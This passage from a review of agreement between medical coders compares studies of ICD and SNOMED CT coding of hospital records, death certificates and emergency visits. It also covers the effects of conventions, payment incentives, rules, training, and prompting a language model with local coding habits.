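In a second set of 494 records, agreement was again 50% for exact codes, but 74% for disease groups. Nesterov and colleagues illustrate the difference with conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye with eight more specific codes under category H10. A doctor who has recognised the disease still has to decide whether it is, for example, "other acute" or "unspecified acute" conjunctivitis.

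The best result with prepared texts comes from a test of ICD-11 in China. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, describe a national pilot in which hospital staff took a two-day online course and then an exam. The exam had 25 short cases and diagnoses to code, 18 of which needed post-coordination. The researchers picked one participant at random from each of 58 hospitals and calculated an alpha of 0.792. These participants gave the complete correct answer 82.9% of the time and the correct main part of the code 92.2%.

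The alpha of 0.792 is just below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80 and much higher than anything in the strict ASSESS CT results. But it comes only from the exam, not from the more than 870,000 real patients the hospitals later coded with ICD-11. The trainers had chosen the exam cases from a collection of exercises and agreed on the answers beforehand, so cases with no clear answer were less likely to appear. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, two clinical coders used ICD-11 on real hospital charts. After 40 charts, their kappa was only 0.50 for the main condition alone, with codes at a broader level than the most specific one. Their kappa exceeded 0.8 only after more training and discussion.

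### Re-coding death certificates

A death certificate is much shorter than a hospital record, but the coder has to decide what caused the death. Part I lists the chain of conditions that led to death, and Part II lists other conditions that contributed. The coder selects one of these conditions as the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. National statistics usually count each death once, under that cause.

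In 2007, four coders in the Netherlands recoded 10,833 death certificates from May 2005. All four gave the same underlying cause on 78% of the certificates, according to *Reliability of causes-of-death statistics* (Grippo, Grande and colleagues, 2015). Pairs of coders agreed on 87% of four-character codes, 89% of three-character categories and 94% of chapters.

The Dutch figures of 87% agreement for pairs and 78% for all four coders are consistent with each other. If each coder independently departs from the usual code on 6% of the certificates, two coders will both give the usual code on 0.94² = 88% of them, and all four will do so on 0.94⁴ = 78%. The German figure of 46.8% is for pairs of coding specialists, so the comparable Dutch figure is 87%. Comparing it with the 78% would understate the difference between the two studies.

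The Dutch researchers also compared the codes that each coder gave the same certificate at different times. The four- or three-character codes matched 88–90% of the time, hardly more often than those of two different coders. If coders had strong personal conventions, they would agree with themselves much more often than with their colleagues. The researchers concluded that the process "is not bound by individual preferences of coders". On difficult certificates, a coder's choice seems to vary from one occasion to the next.

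That comparison cannot detect conventions that all four coders share. The Dutch statistics office had accumulated 1,024 such rules of its own, according to *Van handmatig naar automatisch coderen van doodsoorzaken* (Harteloh, 2015), a report on the change from manual to automatic coding. About 700 covered medical terms missing from the ICD index, about 200 concerned how long a condition had lasted, and about 100 helped coders select the underlying cause where the international instructions were not specific enough.

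The office then ran certificates from 2009 through Iris, a program that applies international decision tables. On the 86,893 certificates in the comparison, Iris and the Dutch coders gave the same four-character code about 78% of the time. Agreement was almost 85% for categories and almost 90% for chapters. The comparison excluded about a third of the certificates because Iris couldn't process them fully, so agreement on all certificates might have been lower.

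One frequent disagreement was about death certificates that listed pneumonia in Part I and dementia in Part II. The Dutch coders selected pneumonia, because the doctor had not written that dementia caused it. Iris selected dementia, on the assumption that the person would not otherwise have died of pneumonia. Harteloh did not consider the coders' choice an error. About 21% of all the disagreement came from ICD updates that the office had never adopted for manual coding. Without those disagreements, agreement would have been about 83%, still below the 87% between two Dutch coders. The office's conventions had probably made its coders more consistent with one another than with the international rules.

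Two German offices agreed much less often. In *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany*, Winkler, Ott and Becher (2009) obtained 372 death certificates that one state's statistical office had already coded, and had a professional coding office in another state code them again. The offices gave the same four-character code in 46% of cases, the same category in 56% and the same chapter in 78%.

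One certificate listed hypostatic pneumonia, which is common in bedridden patients, as the immediate cause of death. It listed a stroke and heart failure as the causes of the pneumonia, and ischaemic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, as the underlying disease. One office coded the cardiomyopathy and the other coded the stroke. Under the international rules, the coder selects the condition on the lowest line if it could have caused everything above it, and otherwise looks for the start of the sequence leading to the immediate cause. The offices disagreed about whether the first rule applied, and Winkler and colleagues could not determine from the certificate which was right.

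Despite these disagreements, the totals were similar because the errors largely cancelled out. One office attributed 153 deaths to diseases of the circulatory system and the other 158, although they agreed on only 126 of those deaths. The cancer totals were further apart, at 128 and 117. A health ministry could use either office's data to count deaths from circulatory disease, but a researcher who wants to know which patients died of it would get noticeably different groups from the two offices.

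Coders in different offices do not always disagree this much. *Reliability of cause of death coding* (Antini, Rajs and colleagues, 2015) compared a coder at the Chilean health ministry with a coding instructor from the United States. They independently coded 515 Chilean death certificates and agreed on 81% of four-character codes, 87% of categories and 94% of chapters. The sample was narrower than the German one, covering only people aged 60 or over whose recorded cause of death was heart disease or a condition often connected with heart failure.

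### An audit of emergency visits

Peng, Eastwood and colleagues, in *Coding reliability and agreement of international classification of disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)*, studied 1,636 visits to 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada. Hospital coders had coded the visits as part of their normal work. Auditors reviewed the same charts and chose a main diagnosis under the same national guidelines. They agreed with the hospital coders on 82.2% of four-character codes and 86.5% of categories. Kappa was 0.82 and 0.86, almost the same as the agreement rates, because so many codes were in use that chance agreement was close to zero.

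Agreement varied widely between cities. On four-character codes it was 91.1% in Calgary and 68.6% in Edmonton, and in individual hospitals it ranged from 57.9% to 93.4%. A single coding coordinator audited every Calgary record, while students audited the other records and experienced coordinators checked the students' work. Calgary's coders may have been better, or the coordinator may have shared their conventions.

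Emergency visits are also simpler than hospital stays. Many of the most common diagnoses in the Alberta sample were complaints such as abdominal pain, headache or a cut on the hand. Peng and colleagues cite about 77% agreement on the category of the main diagnosis for Canadian hospital inpatients, nearly ten points below their own figure. Inpatient agreement rises to 85.4%, almost closing the gap, if one ignores which role the coder gave to the diagnosis. Much of the extra disagreement about inpatients was therefore over which diagnosis was the main one, not whether the patient had it.

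### Agreement falls as codes become finer

Coders agreed less often on more specific codes in every study that compared levels. The table shows agreement on a single code per record, either the main diagnosis or the underlying cause of death. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of differing codes that were in the same chapter.

| Comparison | Most specific code | Category | Chapter | Differing codes in the same chapter |
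|---|---|---|---|---|
| German discharge letters, specialists | 47% | – | 81% | 64% |
| German discharge letters, managers | 29% | – | 78% | 69% |
| German death certificates, two offices | 46% | 56% | 78% | 60% |
| Dutch death certificates, pairs of coders | 87% | 89% | 94% | 54% |
| Dutch death certificates, coders and Iris | 78% | 85% | 90% | 55% |
| Chilean death certificates, two coders | 81% | 87% | 94% | 70% |
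| Canadian emergency visits | 82% | 87% | – | – |

About 50% to 70% of the mismatches were within one chapter, but that doesn't make them trivial. The circulatory chapter includes both strokes and heart attacks, so the two German offices that disagreed about the certificate with pneumonia still agreed on the chapter. Comparing codes at a broader level also doesn't always remove many mismatches. In the Canadian audit, only about a quarter disappeared when the researchers compared three characters instead of four.

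Some of the improvement in agreement is automatic, because merging codes can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. Kappa is a better test because it corrects for chance agreement, which also rises when there are fewer options. In the German hospital experiment, the specialists' kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.72, and in general practice it rose from below 0.2 to almost 0.7. People therefore share broad distinctions better than fine ones.

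The Chilean certificates are an exception. Kappa for the underlying cause was 0.77 for four-character codes and 0.84 for categories, but fell to 0.76 for chapters, even though the coders agreed on 94% of chapters. Most certificates belonged in the same chapter because the researchers had selected mainly deaths from heart disease. The figures imply that the coders would have agreed on about 76% of chapters by chance, which left little room for skill to improve agreement.

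The length of the code list matters less than how finely it divides the cases that people have to code. The ASSESS CT annotators did no worse with seven times as many concepts, presumably because most of the additional ones were irrelevant to their texts. An extra code for a rare tropical disease will cause few disagreements in a German practice, but splitting a common disease into "unspecified" and "other" forms gives coders another decision to make for every patient who has it.

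### Chronic illness and several diseases at once

Dutch coders agreed on more than 90% of deaths from cancer and heart attacks, but on less than 70% of deaths from chronic diseases such as diabetes and kidney failure. Grippo and colleagues describe a similar result from Taiwan, where an expert reviewer re-coded 5,621 death certificates with ICD-9, the previous revision. Kappa was 0.94 for cancers and 0.97 for injuries and poisoning, but 0.74 for kidney diseases and for diseases related to high blood pressure. The coders of the Chilean certificates agreed on the four-character code for 92% of deaths from heart attacks and 60% of deaths from type 2 diabetes, though the diabetes group included only 28 deaths.

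The main difficulty with chronic diseases on death certificates is probably choosing between them rather than coding each one. In German general practice, where people coded one problem at a time, kappa was slightly higher for chronic problems than for new ones at all three levels. But someone who dies with diabetes, kidney failure and heart disease has three plausible underlying causes, each of which could have contributed to the others, and the coder has to choose one. Cancer and injuries usually leave less doubt about the underlying cause.

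Results from the Chilean study support this explanation. Agreement on four-character codes was 87% when the certificate listed one cause, 85% when it listed two or three, and 74% when it listed four or more. Age made no significant difference, although everyone in the sample was at least 60. Grippo and colleagues note that chronic disease, old age and long lists of conditions tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

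However, selecting the underlying cause can't explain all the disagreement. Antini and colleagues found 76% agreement on the codes for all conditions on the certificates, compared with 81% for the underlying cause alone. Agreement was lowest on the first line, where doctors give the immediate cause of death. There, the two coders consistently used different codes for "cardiac arrest", and this mismatch appeared in 27% of cases. The coders had different conventions for this common phrase, and coding it didn't require them to select a cause.

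### Do auditors agree because they see the first code?

People who re-coded routine records often agreed about 80% of the time, while the German coding specialists agreed less than half the time. The difference might arise because auditors who can see the existing code accept it unless it is clearly wrong, which would inflate the agreement rate. Testing this explanation requires checking whether the second person in each study could see the existing code.

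| Study | Could the second person see the first code? | Agreement on the most specific code |
|---|---|---|
| French intensive care | No | 34% (all three physicians) |
| German death certificates | Probably not | 46% |
| Chilean death certificates | No, the coders worked independently | 81% |
| Dutch coders and Iris | No, Iris used only the certificate | 78% |
| Dutch coders | Unclear | 87% (pairs) |
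| Canadian emergency visits | Unclear | 82% |

Winkler and colleagues do not mention blinding, but the second German office had no obvious way to see the first office's codes. It worked from copies of the death certificates supplied by local health offices, while the first office's codes came from a separate database. Peng and colleagues say the Canadian auditors assigned codes "independently", but not whether they could see the original code. Grippo and colleagues do not mention whether the Dutch coders could see the codes from 2005.

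Agreement can be high even when the first code is hidden. The Chilean and American coders reached 81%, and Iris matched the Dutch coders 78% of the time without access to their codes. Blinding alone can't explain the low agreement in the French study, because the results of the German offices and of the Chilean and American coders were 35 percentage points apart, though they probably worked under similar conditions. In Canada, agreement within the same audit was 91% in one city and 69% in another.

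Seeing the first code may still influence a coder's choice. When all four Dutch coders agreed, they nearly always agreed with the code from 2005 too, and they jointly changed it in only 2.2% of cases. They may have been reluctant to overrule it, or most certificates that four people agree on may just be easy to code. In Alberta, the experienced coordinators who checked the students' audits could see what the students had written, and they tended to side with the students against the hospital coder. Measuring the effect would require showing the first code to some auditors and hiding it from others, which none of these studies did.

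The kind of record explains more of the difference. An emergency department visit for a headache has one obvious main diagnosis, while patients in the French intensive care database had between four and five diagnoses on average. The comparison with Iris suggests that shared habits within an office also matter. High agreement between a hospital's coders and an auditor from the same organisation is therefore weak evidence that coders elsewhere would choose the same codes.

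### When clinicians make the diagnosis themselves

Coders work from diagnoses that doctors have written down, and doctors disagree about diagnoses too. In the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, clinicians separately interviewed and diagnosed the same patients. For major depression, kappa was 0.28. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of all patients, but that the second clinician confirmed only half of the first one's diagnoses of depression. The clinicians had written criteria and a yes-or-no decision, so the length of a code list can't explain their disagreement. Some of it may have arisen because patients described their symptoms differently in the two interviews, which can't happen when two coders read the same discharge letter.

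## Why coders disagree: error, missing information and differing conventions

An agreement rate does not show why two people chose different codes. Two groups of researchers examined individual codes to find out and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues attributed most mismatches to human failings such as carelessness. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) found that most of the disagreement remained after auditors removed the errors, and they attributed what remained to differing conventions.

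### Mismatches with an expert reference standard

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues examined the English SNOMED CT annotations from the ASSESS CT project, for which alpha was between 0.37 and 0.64. Two coding experts wrote a reference standard for the same 20 texts. The experts could see both annotators' work, and they looked for more precise codes even where the annotators agreed. They divided the texts into 231 chunks, each a word or phrase with one clinical meaning. A chunk counted as a match only if the codes were identical.

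| Who matched the reference standard | Chunks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators | 50 | 21.6% |
| Only the first annotator | 39 | 16.9% |
| Only the second annotator | 50 | 21.6% |
| Neither annotator | 92 | 39.8% |

The two annotators chose the same codes for 17 of the 92 chunks in the last row. Including the 50 chunks in the first row, they agreed on 67 chunks, or 29%. The experts therefore rejected a quarter of the answers the annotators agreed on. Either the annotators often made the same mistake, or the experts had preferences that two medically trained people did not share.

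The researchers then assigned one or more causes to each mismatch.

| Cause | Times assigned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human issues | 156 | The search tool showed the code for chronic intractable pain only to people who typed a wildcard character before "intractable pain" |
| Gaps in the guideline | 38 | For "guided by the blood pressure", one annotator coded a finding about blood pressure and the other coded blood pressure as a thing to measure |
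| Ontology issues | 22 | "Malignant lymphoma" has one code as a disease and another as an abnormal form of tissue |
| Interface terms (synonyms that help people search) | 22 | "Worried" and "anxiety" are separate concepts, but "anxious cognitions" is a synonym for "worried" |
| Language issues | 9 | A text says that doctors treated an aneurysm of the internal iliac "inside the artery", and the reader has to work out which artery |

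Human issues make up 63% of the 247 causes of disagreement. Some are typing errors, which are label noise because the annotator would correct them on a second look. But a second look would not reliably correct other causes in this category, such as gaps in medical knowledge, unfamiliar abbreviations, failed searches, and breaches of the rule to use as few codes as possible.

Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues did not ask the annotators for their reasons, and they acknowledge that they could not divide the category further without more guesswork. As an estimate of label noise, 63% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

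Guideline gaps, ontology issues and interface terms together account for another third of the causes. Most of these are cases of concept ambiguity, where more than one code seemed to fit and the annotators had no clear rule for choosing. In the blood pressure example, the researchers preferred the code for a thing to measure, but thought one could also argue for a third code, for the act of taking the blood pressure. In another text, an examination had found "slight bleeding" near a heart valve. One annotator took "slight" to mean a small amount of blood, while the other took it to mean mild severity.

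### One note, two defensible lists

Shing and colleagues used ACI-Bench, a public collection of 207 clinical notes from simulated conversations between doctors and patients. Two teams had already assigned ICD-10-CM codes to these notes, separately and for different projects. On the 110 notes that Shing and colleagues compared, the average Jaccard overlap between the teams' code lists was 73%.

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025), two annotators coded each note and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. The annotators also marked codes proposed by software as valid or invalid. *MedCodER* (Das Baksi, Soba and colleagues, 2025) relied on one expert coder with more than 20 years' experience, and recorded the diagnosis and supporting text for every code. Arbitration probably removed many slips from the first team's list before anyone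 compared it with the second team's, which still contains any slips or habits of its one coder.

To separate errors from conventions, Shing and colleagues had two other clinical coders audit the lists. The auditors compared the two lists for each note side by side, marked every code as defensible or not, and gave a written reason for each rejection. They accepted 202 of the 225 codes from the Yuan team (90%) and 197 of the 228 from the Das Baksi team (86%). Removing the rejected codes raised the overlap only from 73% to 77%.

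In one note, the two teams' lists had no code in common, giving a Jaccard overlap of zero. Both teams coded the patient's constipation, one as K59.09 ("other constipation") and the other as K59.00 ("constipation, unspecified"). One team also reported that the patient was not vaccinated against COVID-19 (Z28.310), while the other reported quadriplegia (G82.50). An auditor judged all four codes defensible. Shing and colleagues conclude that the gap remaining after the audit is "style, not clinical disagreement", where "style" means coding convention.

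The small rise in overlap from 73% to 77% makes errors look rarer than they probably were. If the codes from all 110 notes are pooled, a 73% overlap means that about 191 codes were on both lists and about 71 were on only one. The auditors rejected 54 codes in total, counting a code twice if both teams had used it. If all 54 had been among the 71 disputed codes, the overlap would have risen to about 92%. It rose much less, so the auditors probably also rejected codes that both teams had chosen. An overlap of 77% implies that they rejected about 18 of the shared codes (9%) and 19 of the disputed ones (27%). These figures are rough, because Shing and colleagues averaged the overlap note by note, but they suggest that about a quarter of the disputed codes were errors.

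The true share of errors could be higher, because the auditors judged only the codes that were present. If quadriplegia belongs on the list, the team that left it out may have overlooked it. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (CMS and NCHS, 2026), which are legally binding in the US, instruct coders to review the entire record. A forgotten code is label noise, but in this audit it looks the same as a deliberate decision to report less.

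The auditors may also have been lenient. "Unspecified" is for a record with too little detail to support a more specific code, while "other" is for a type of constipation that has no code of its own. A note should normally support only one of these. With only two auditors, the results depend a good deal on how strict each one was, and Shing and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed.

A year earlier, Yuan and colleagues had attributed the difference between the datasets to quality. They called the other team's annotations "less consistent" and reported that outside clinical experts had rated the Yuan team's dataset more highly. Shing was an author of both papers. The audit does not settle the question, because a difference between 90% and 86% could easily arise by chance with so few codes.

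### Telling a language model the local convention

Shing and colleagues also tested whether knowing a dataset's convention helps to predict its codes. They describe coding as

p(code | note, ψ)

which is the probability that a coder assigns a code, given the note and a convention ψ (the Greek letter psi). The official rules limit which codes are possible, and ψ determines which of those the coder picks. If ψ were only random variation, a description of it would not improve predictions.

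The researchers described each convention with ten scores from 1 to 5. Four concern procedure codes, such as how much evidence a coder wants before reporting a procedure. The other six concern diagnoses:

| Habit | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems to code | Only the main complaint | Every problem in the note |
| Inference | Only diagnoses that the doctor named | Diagnoses inferred from tests, drugs or context |
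| Administrative codes, such as vaccination status | None | All that apply |
| Specificity | Always "unspecified" | The most specific code that one can infer |
| Need for active treatment | Only conditions whose treatment changed | Any condition in the note |
| Accompanying illnesses | None | All of them |

A language model read a sample of notes with their human codes and scored each one. The researchers averaged the scores for each dataset and turned the averages into written instructions. For example, a score of 3 for the first habit became an instruction to code the main complaint and any problem the doctor dealt with that day. The researchers added these instructions to the prompt of Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, and had it code other notes from the same dataset without further training.

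They measured its performance with F1, which is twice the number of shared codes divided by the combined length of the two lists. Two three-code lists that share two codes have an F1 of 4/6 (67%) and a Jaccard overlap of 50%. The table shows F1 for diagnosis codes with a simple prompt and with one that the researchers had improved as much as they could without describing any convention.

| Dataset | Simple prompt | Simple prompt with local convention | Improved prompt | Improved prompt with local convention |
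|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of outpatient conversations | 44.5 | 59.1 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8 | 55.2 | 38.5 | 56.1 |
| ACI-Bench, Yuan team | 47.7 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| ACI-Bench, Das Baksi team | 45.8 | 65.9 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| MIMIC-IV, hospital inpatients | 48.8 | 46.1 | 45.5 | 46.5 |

With the simple prompt, the local convention raised F1 on all four outpatient datasets, by up to 26 points. A deliberately wrong convention, with every score set to 5, lowered F1 by 10 to 21 points on all five datasets. These changes show that Claude followed the instructions.

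But much of the improvement had little to do with local habits. On three of the four outpatient datasets, the improved prompt achieved more than half of the gain without describing any convention, and adding the convention raised F1 by only 3 to 5 points. Yuan and colleagues had found that language models tend to report too many codes. The models coded symptoms that a known disease already explained, such as difficulty walking in a patient with a displaced spinal disc. They also coded diagnoses that the doctor only suspected, which coders should not do for outpatients. An instruction to report less would correct such errors even if it described nobody's habits. Setting every score to 1 did not fit either ACI-Bench team, but it raised F1 by 3 points against the Yuan team's codes and by 9 against the Das Baksi team's.

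The notes from several hospitals are better evidence for a local convention. Even with the improved prompt, describing the convention to the model raised F1 by 17.6 points. The codes in this dataset covered little beyond the main complaint and almost never included accompanying illnesses. A model could not have guessed this from the notes. But the codes came from mixed sources, possibly including AI tools, so the convention may come partly from software and billing procedures.

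### Does convention explain the gap between the two teams?

The experiment explains much less about why the ACI-Bench teams disagreed. Their average scores differed by half a point or less on all six diagnosis habits. In a separate comparison on the shared notes, Claude's F1 was 67.5 against either team's codes when it was given a description of a dataset's average convention. Because that description fit both teams equally well, it can't explain why their codes differ.

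Shing and colleagues infer that the ten scores are too coarse and miss some of the teams' habits. That may be right, but random omissions would produce the same result. If each team occasionally forgot a code, their averages would be similar, but their lists would still differ on individual notes. Asking each team to code the same notes again after a few months would help decide between these explanations.

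The researchers also tried an "oracle" condition, in which a language model inferred the convention for each note from its human codes and Claude then had to predict those same codes. If the human list contained only the main complaint, Claude would receive an instruction to code only that. This gives away part of the answer, and Shing and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit. Measured against either team's codes, F1 was about 23 points higher than with the simple prompt, which they take as evidence that conventions operate at the level of single notes. But if a coder forgot an illness, the inferred convention would include the omission as though it were a preference. F1 was also only one to five points higher than when Claude was given the dataset's average convention.

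For hospital inpatients, the local convention lowered F1 from 48.8 to 46.1 with the simple prompt. Shing and colleagues suspect that their scores, developed on outpatient notes, do not suit longer records. Inpatient notes had 14.5 codes on average, compared with 2.3 for outpatient notes, and as a result many inpatient scores were already near the top of the scale.

Missing information is another likely reason for disagreement. MIMIC-IV contains discharge summaries, but *From Documents to Spans* (2026) points out that it lacks other notes the hospital's coders used to assign some of the codes. If a laboratory report showed a kidney problem that the discharge summary left out, a model could not find that diagnosis even if it had learned exactly how the hospital's coders work. Its list of codes would then differ from the coders' list, but neither carelessness nor convention would have caused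 the mismatch.

The Chilean and American coders consistently coded "cardiac arrest" differently from each other. Repeated behaviour like this is stronger evidence of a convention than the fact that a code is defensible.

### Why the two studies divide the blame differently

The people in the two studies had very different experience. The ASSESS CT annotators were doctors or final-year medical students who needed no prior experience with SNOMED CT. They learned the task from a guideline and webinars. The ACI-Bench codes came from experts, and for one of the two lists an arbitrator had already settled the disagreements. One would expect more slips in the first study.

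The annotators also had more ways to make mistakes than the ACI-Bench teams. They had to find codes for body parts, drugs and procedures as well as diseases, working from short fragments and with a search tool that missed some relevant codes. The ACI-Bench teams had complete notes, which needed about two diagnosis codes each.

The standard of comparison probably mattered as much as the people or the task. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues compared every annotation with a single reference standard, so they had to find a cause for every difference. Shing and colleagues asked whether each code was acceptable on its own. An auditor working that way might well have accepted the separate codes that one annotation used for a drug test and a urine specimen. If Shing and colleagues had used one team's list as the reference standard, every difference in the other team's list would have counted as an error,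 even where the auditors had accepted the code.

These differences help reconcile the two sets of results. Among the inexperienced annotators, label noise probably accounted for less than the 63% that the researchers attributed to human issues, and at least a third of the causes looked more like concept ambiguity. By the rough calculation above, errors account for about a quarter of the experts' disputed codes, plus an unknown number of omissions. Concept ambiguity therefore seems to make up a larger share of the disagreement among experienced coders, though neither study measured that share directly.

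### How payment creates conventions

Nobody was billing for the simulated patients in ACI-Bench, so payment is unlikely to explain why those teams disagreed. In ordinary practice, payment gives organisations a reason to develop particular coding habits, and economists have measured this effect on a large scale.

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. In its traditional form, it pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide, and the patient's diagnoses do not affect most of these payments. People can instead join a private plan, which Medicare pays a fixed amount per member. Medicare adjusts this amount by a risk score, calculated partly from diagnosis codes, to compensate plans with sicker members. A plan that reports more diagnoses for the same patient receives more money.

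Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. If a plan would receive $1,000 a month for a member whose diagnoses were coded as in traditional Medicare, the higher scores would bring in another $60 to $160 a month for an equally sick member, before any correction by the regulator.

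This does not mean that 6% to 16% of the codes are false. Dowd (2025) explains in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* that "upcoding" can mean fraud or simply reporting a more complex case than one would if payment did not depend on it. Medicare pays more for a patient with diabetes who also has heart failure, and a plan breaks no rule by looking carefully for heart failure and reporting it when found. Traditional Medicare gives most providers little financial reason to record every illness, so some of the difference may come from incomplete coding there. Auditors who asked only whether each code was defensible would accept many of the extra diagnoses, even though plans reported them for the money.

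The size of the effect is still in dispute. According to MedPAC's *Medicare Payment Advisory Commission Releases Report to Congress on Medicare Payment Policy* (2026), a news release from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, coding will make private plans' risk scores about 4% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. This difference remains after the regulator's annual correction and a new risk model that reduced the effect of coding differences. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for a group that campaigns for private plans, cites an analysis by leaders of the Medicare agency that found a difference of only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC acknowledges in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that researchers often cannot separate the causes of higher coding with the available data.

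Hospitals may also apply habits they developed for one group of patients to everyone else. *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices* used New York State records to compare admissions of the same patients to different hospitals. The patients all had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The researchers looked at secondary diagnoses that hospitals are known to upcode. A patient was 2.5 percentage points more likely to receive at least one of these in a hospital where 40% of patients had private insurance than in one where 10% did. There was no such difference for diagnoses that hospitals are unlikely to upcode.

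The effect is small compared with the 59% of all admissions that included at least one commonly upcoded diagnosis. More testing at hospitals with more privately insured patients probably doesn't explain it, because that should have increased the other diagnoses too. The extra codes probably came from hospital habit rather than a calculation about the individual patient, because the patient's own insurance was the same in both kinds of hospital.

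## What rules, training and software do to agreement

Habits like those of the New York hospitals can form without anyone planning them, but an organisation can also standardise coding on purpose, by writing more rules, training people, or giving them software that suggests codes. A few researchers have tried these remedies and then measured agreement again.

### Writing rules between rounds

In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér and colleagues, 2007), a doctor and a health informatics specialist on the research team matched 972 diagnostic categories to SNOMED CT. They split the categories at random into three sets. For each set, they separately chose one pre-coordinated concept per category, then compared their answers and agreed on new rules before starting the next set.

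| | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 323 | 326 | 323 |
| Both chose the same concept | 69% | 78% | 83% |
| Mismatches from human error | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Mismatches from the structure or content of the two systems | 86 | 61 | 51 |

The rise from the first set to the third is unlikely to be due to chance. The last step, from 78% to 83%, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Vikström and colleagues doubt that better rules would have raised agreement much further.

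The rules mostly reduced concept ambiguity. The third set had 46 fewer mismatches than the first, and 35 of those 46 were of the kind that the researchers blamed on the two systems. One rule gave diseases priority over abnormal forms of tissue, which settles the choice between the two codes for "malignant lymphoma" that had caused trouble in the ASSESS CT project. For categories that no single concept fits, such as "other disorders of kidney and ureter", the pair agreed to match whichever term came first. This rule made both people choose "disorder of kidney", although "disorder of ureter" would have been just as defensible and either choice leaves out an organ.

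They had no rule for choosing between a "disorder" and a "finding", which are separate in SNOMED CT. For the category "tics", one chose the disorder and the other chose the finding.

The pair agreed least on the ICD chapter on reasons for contact with health services, which includes many social and administrative matters. They chose the same concept for only 23% of its categories. One of these is "person consulting for explanation of investigation findings". SNOMED CT has separate concepts for persons and patients, and the ICD category does not specify which applies. The pair wrote a rule for this chapter, which was to check whether each category described a procedure or a state. The 23% combines all three sets, so it doesn't show whether the rule helped.

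A bigger weakness of the design is that the people who wrote the rules were also the people whose agreement rose. They had practised on hundreds of categories and discussed their differences, so they may have learned to predict each other. The study had no comparison pair who practised without writing rules.

The closest thing to a comparison is a German study by Vorisek, Klopfenstein and colleagues, *Evaluating Suitability of SNOMED CT in Structured Searches for COVID-19 Studies* (2021). Two doctors with experience of medical terminologies matched 205 data items to SNOMED CT without any rules, and they chose the same concept for 58% of the items. About three quarters of the mismatches were between similar concepts, such as "vomiting" as a disorder and as a finding. The Swedish pair, who began with a few general principles, reached 69% agreement in their first round, but they were matching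 different material.

Discussion can raise agreement much more than rules do. Vikström and colleagues cite a study of parish nurses' notes in which two people agreed on 58% of codes. Correcting mistakes brought this to 68%, and talking over the remaining differences brought it to 93%. The last figure includes disputes the two settled by talking, so it doesn't measure how often they would agree on the next batch if they worked alone.

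### An hour of training and a tool that shows other people's choices

Varghese and colleagues recruited six final-year medical students who had no experience with the Unified Medical Language System. This coding system combines many vocabularies, including SNOMED CT and ICD-10, and has more than three million concepts. Three students coded free-text entry criteria from clinical trials, and three coded items from structured hospital forms. They coded the first batch after a 15-minute introduction. Each student then had an hour of individual training and started using a tool that searched more than 300,000 previously coded items and suggested the codes other people had chosen for similar wording.

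Alpha rose from 0.19 to 0.43 on the free text and from 0.50 to 0.62 on the forms. The second gain is less certain because its before and after confidence intervals overlap slightly. The results look different when one separates the items to which all three students gave a single code from the rest, which Varghese and colleagues call post-coordinated.

| | Items before | Alpha before | Items after | Alpha after |
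|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, single code | 20 | 0.64 | 67 | 0.78 |
| Free text, post-coordinated | 122 | 0.12 | 83 | 0.16 |
| Forms, single code | 102 | 0.72 | 116 | 0.76 |
| Forms, post-coordinated | 57 | 0.12 | 33 | 0.15 |

Agreement on post-coordinated items hardly changed, but the proportion of free-text items given a single code rose from 14% to 45%. If only this mix had changed, and alpha within each group had stayed the same, overall alpha for free text would have risen from 0.19 to about 0.35. That rise is roughly two thirds of the actual gain, and the fraction is similar for the forms. This calculation treats overall alpha as a weighted average of the two groups, which isn't strictly correct, but it reproduces the published totals to within 0.01.

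The students were trained to prefer single codes, and the tool tended to suggest them, so the study can't separate the effects of the training and the tool. The free-text criteria in the second batch also contained fewer concepts that were new to the students. Some of the gain may therefore have come from practice.

The way the researchers sorted the items exaggerates how much less the students agreed on combinations of codes than on single codes. An item counted as single-code only if all three students had each used one code. If two of them used one code and the third used two, the item went into the post-coordinated group, where it was bound to add mismatches. Before the training, for example, two students gave "written informed consent" the same code and the third assembled a combination.

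Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in the Chinese ICD-11 exam by sorting the cases by the correct answer, not the answers people gave. Alpha was 0.85 and accuracy about 91% for the seven cases that needed no post-coordination, compared with 0.76 and about 79% for the 18 that did. Combinations were still harder, but by much less than in the German study. The Chinese participants' software showed them which details they could add to a code, and the exam cases tended to have clear answers.

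With real patients, coders' most common error seems to be leaving out the extra codes. *ICD-11 and diabetes*, a review article, describes a 2025 Chilean pilot covering 457 hospital discharges, in which reviewers found 33 errors in the main diagnosis, all but one of them omissions of post-coordination. The review also reports that the UK's Office for National Statistics found that coders applied ICD-11's optional extension codes differently, partly because more than one code can express the same thing.

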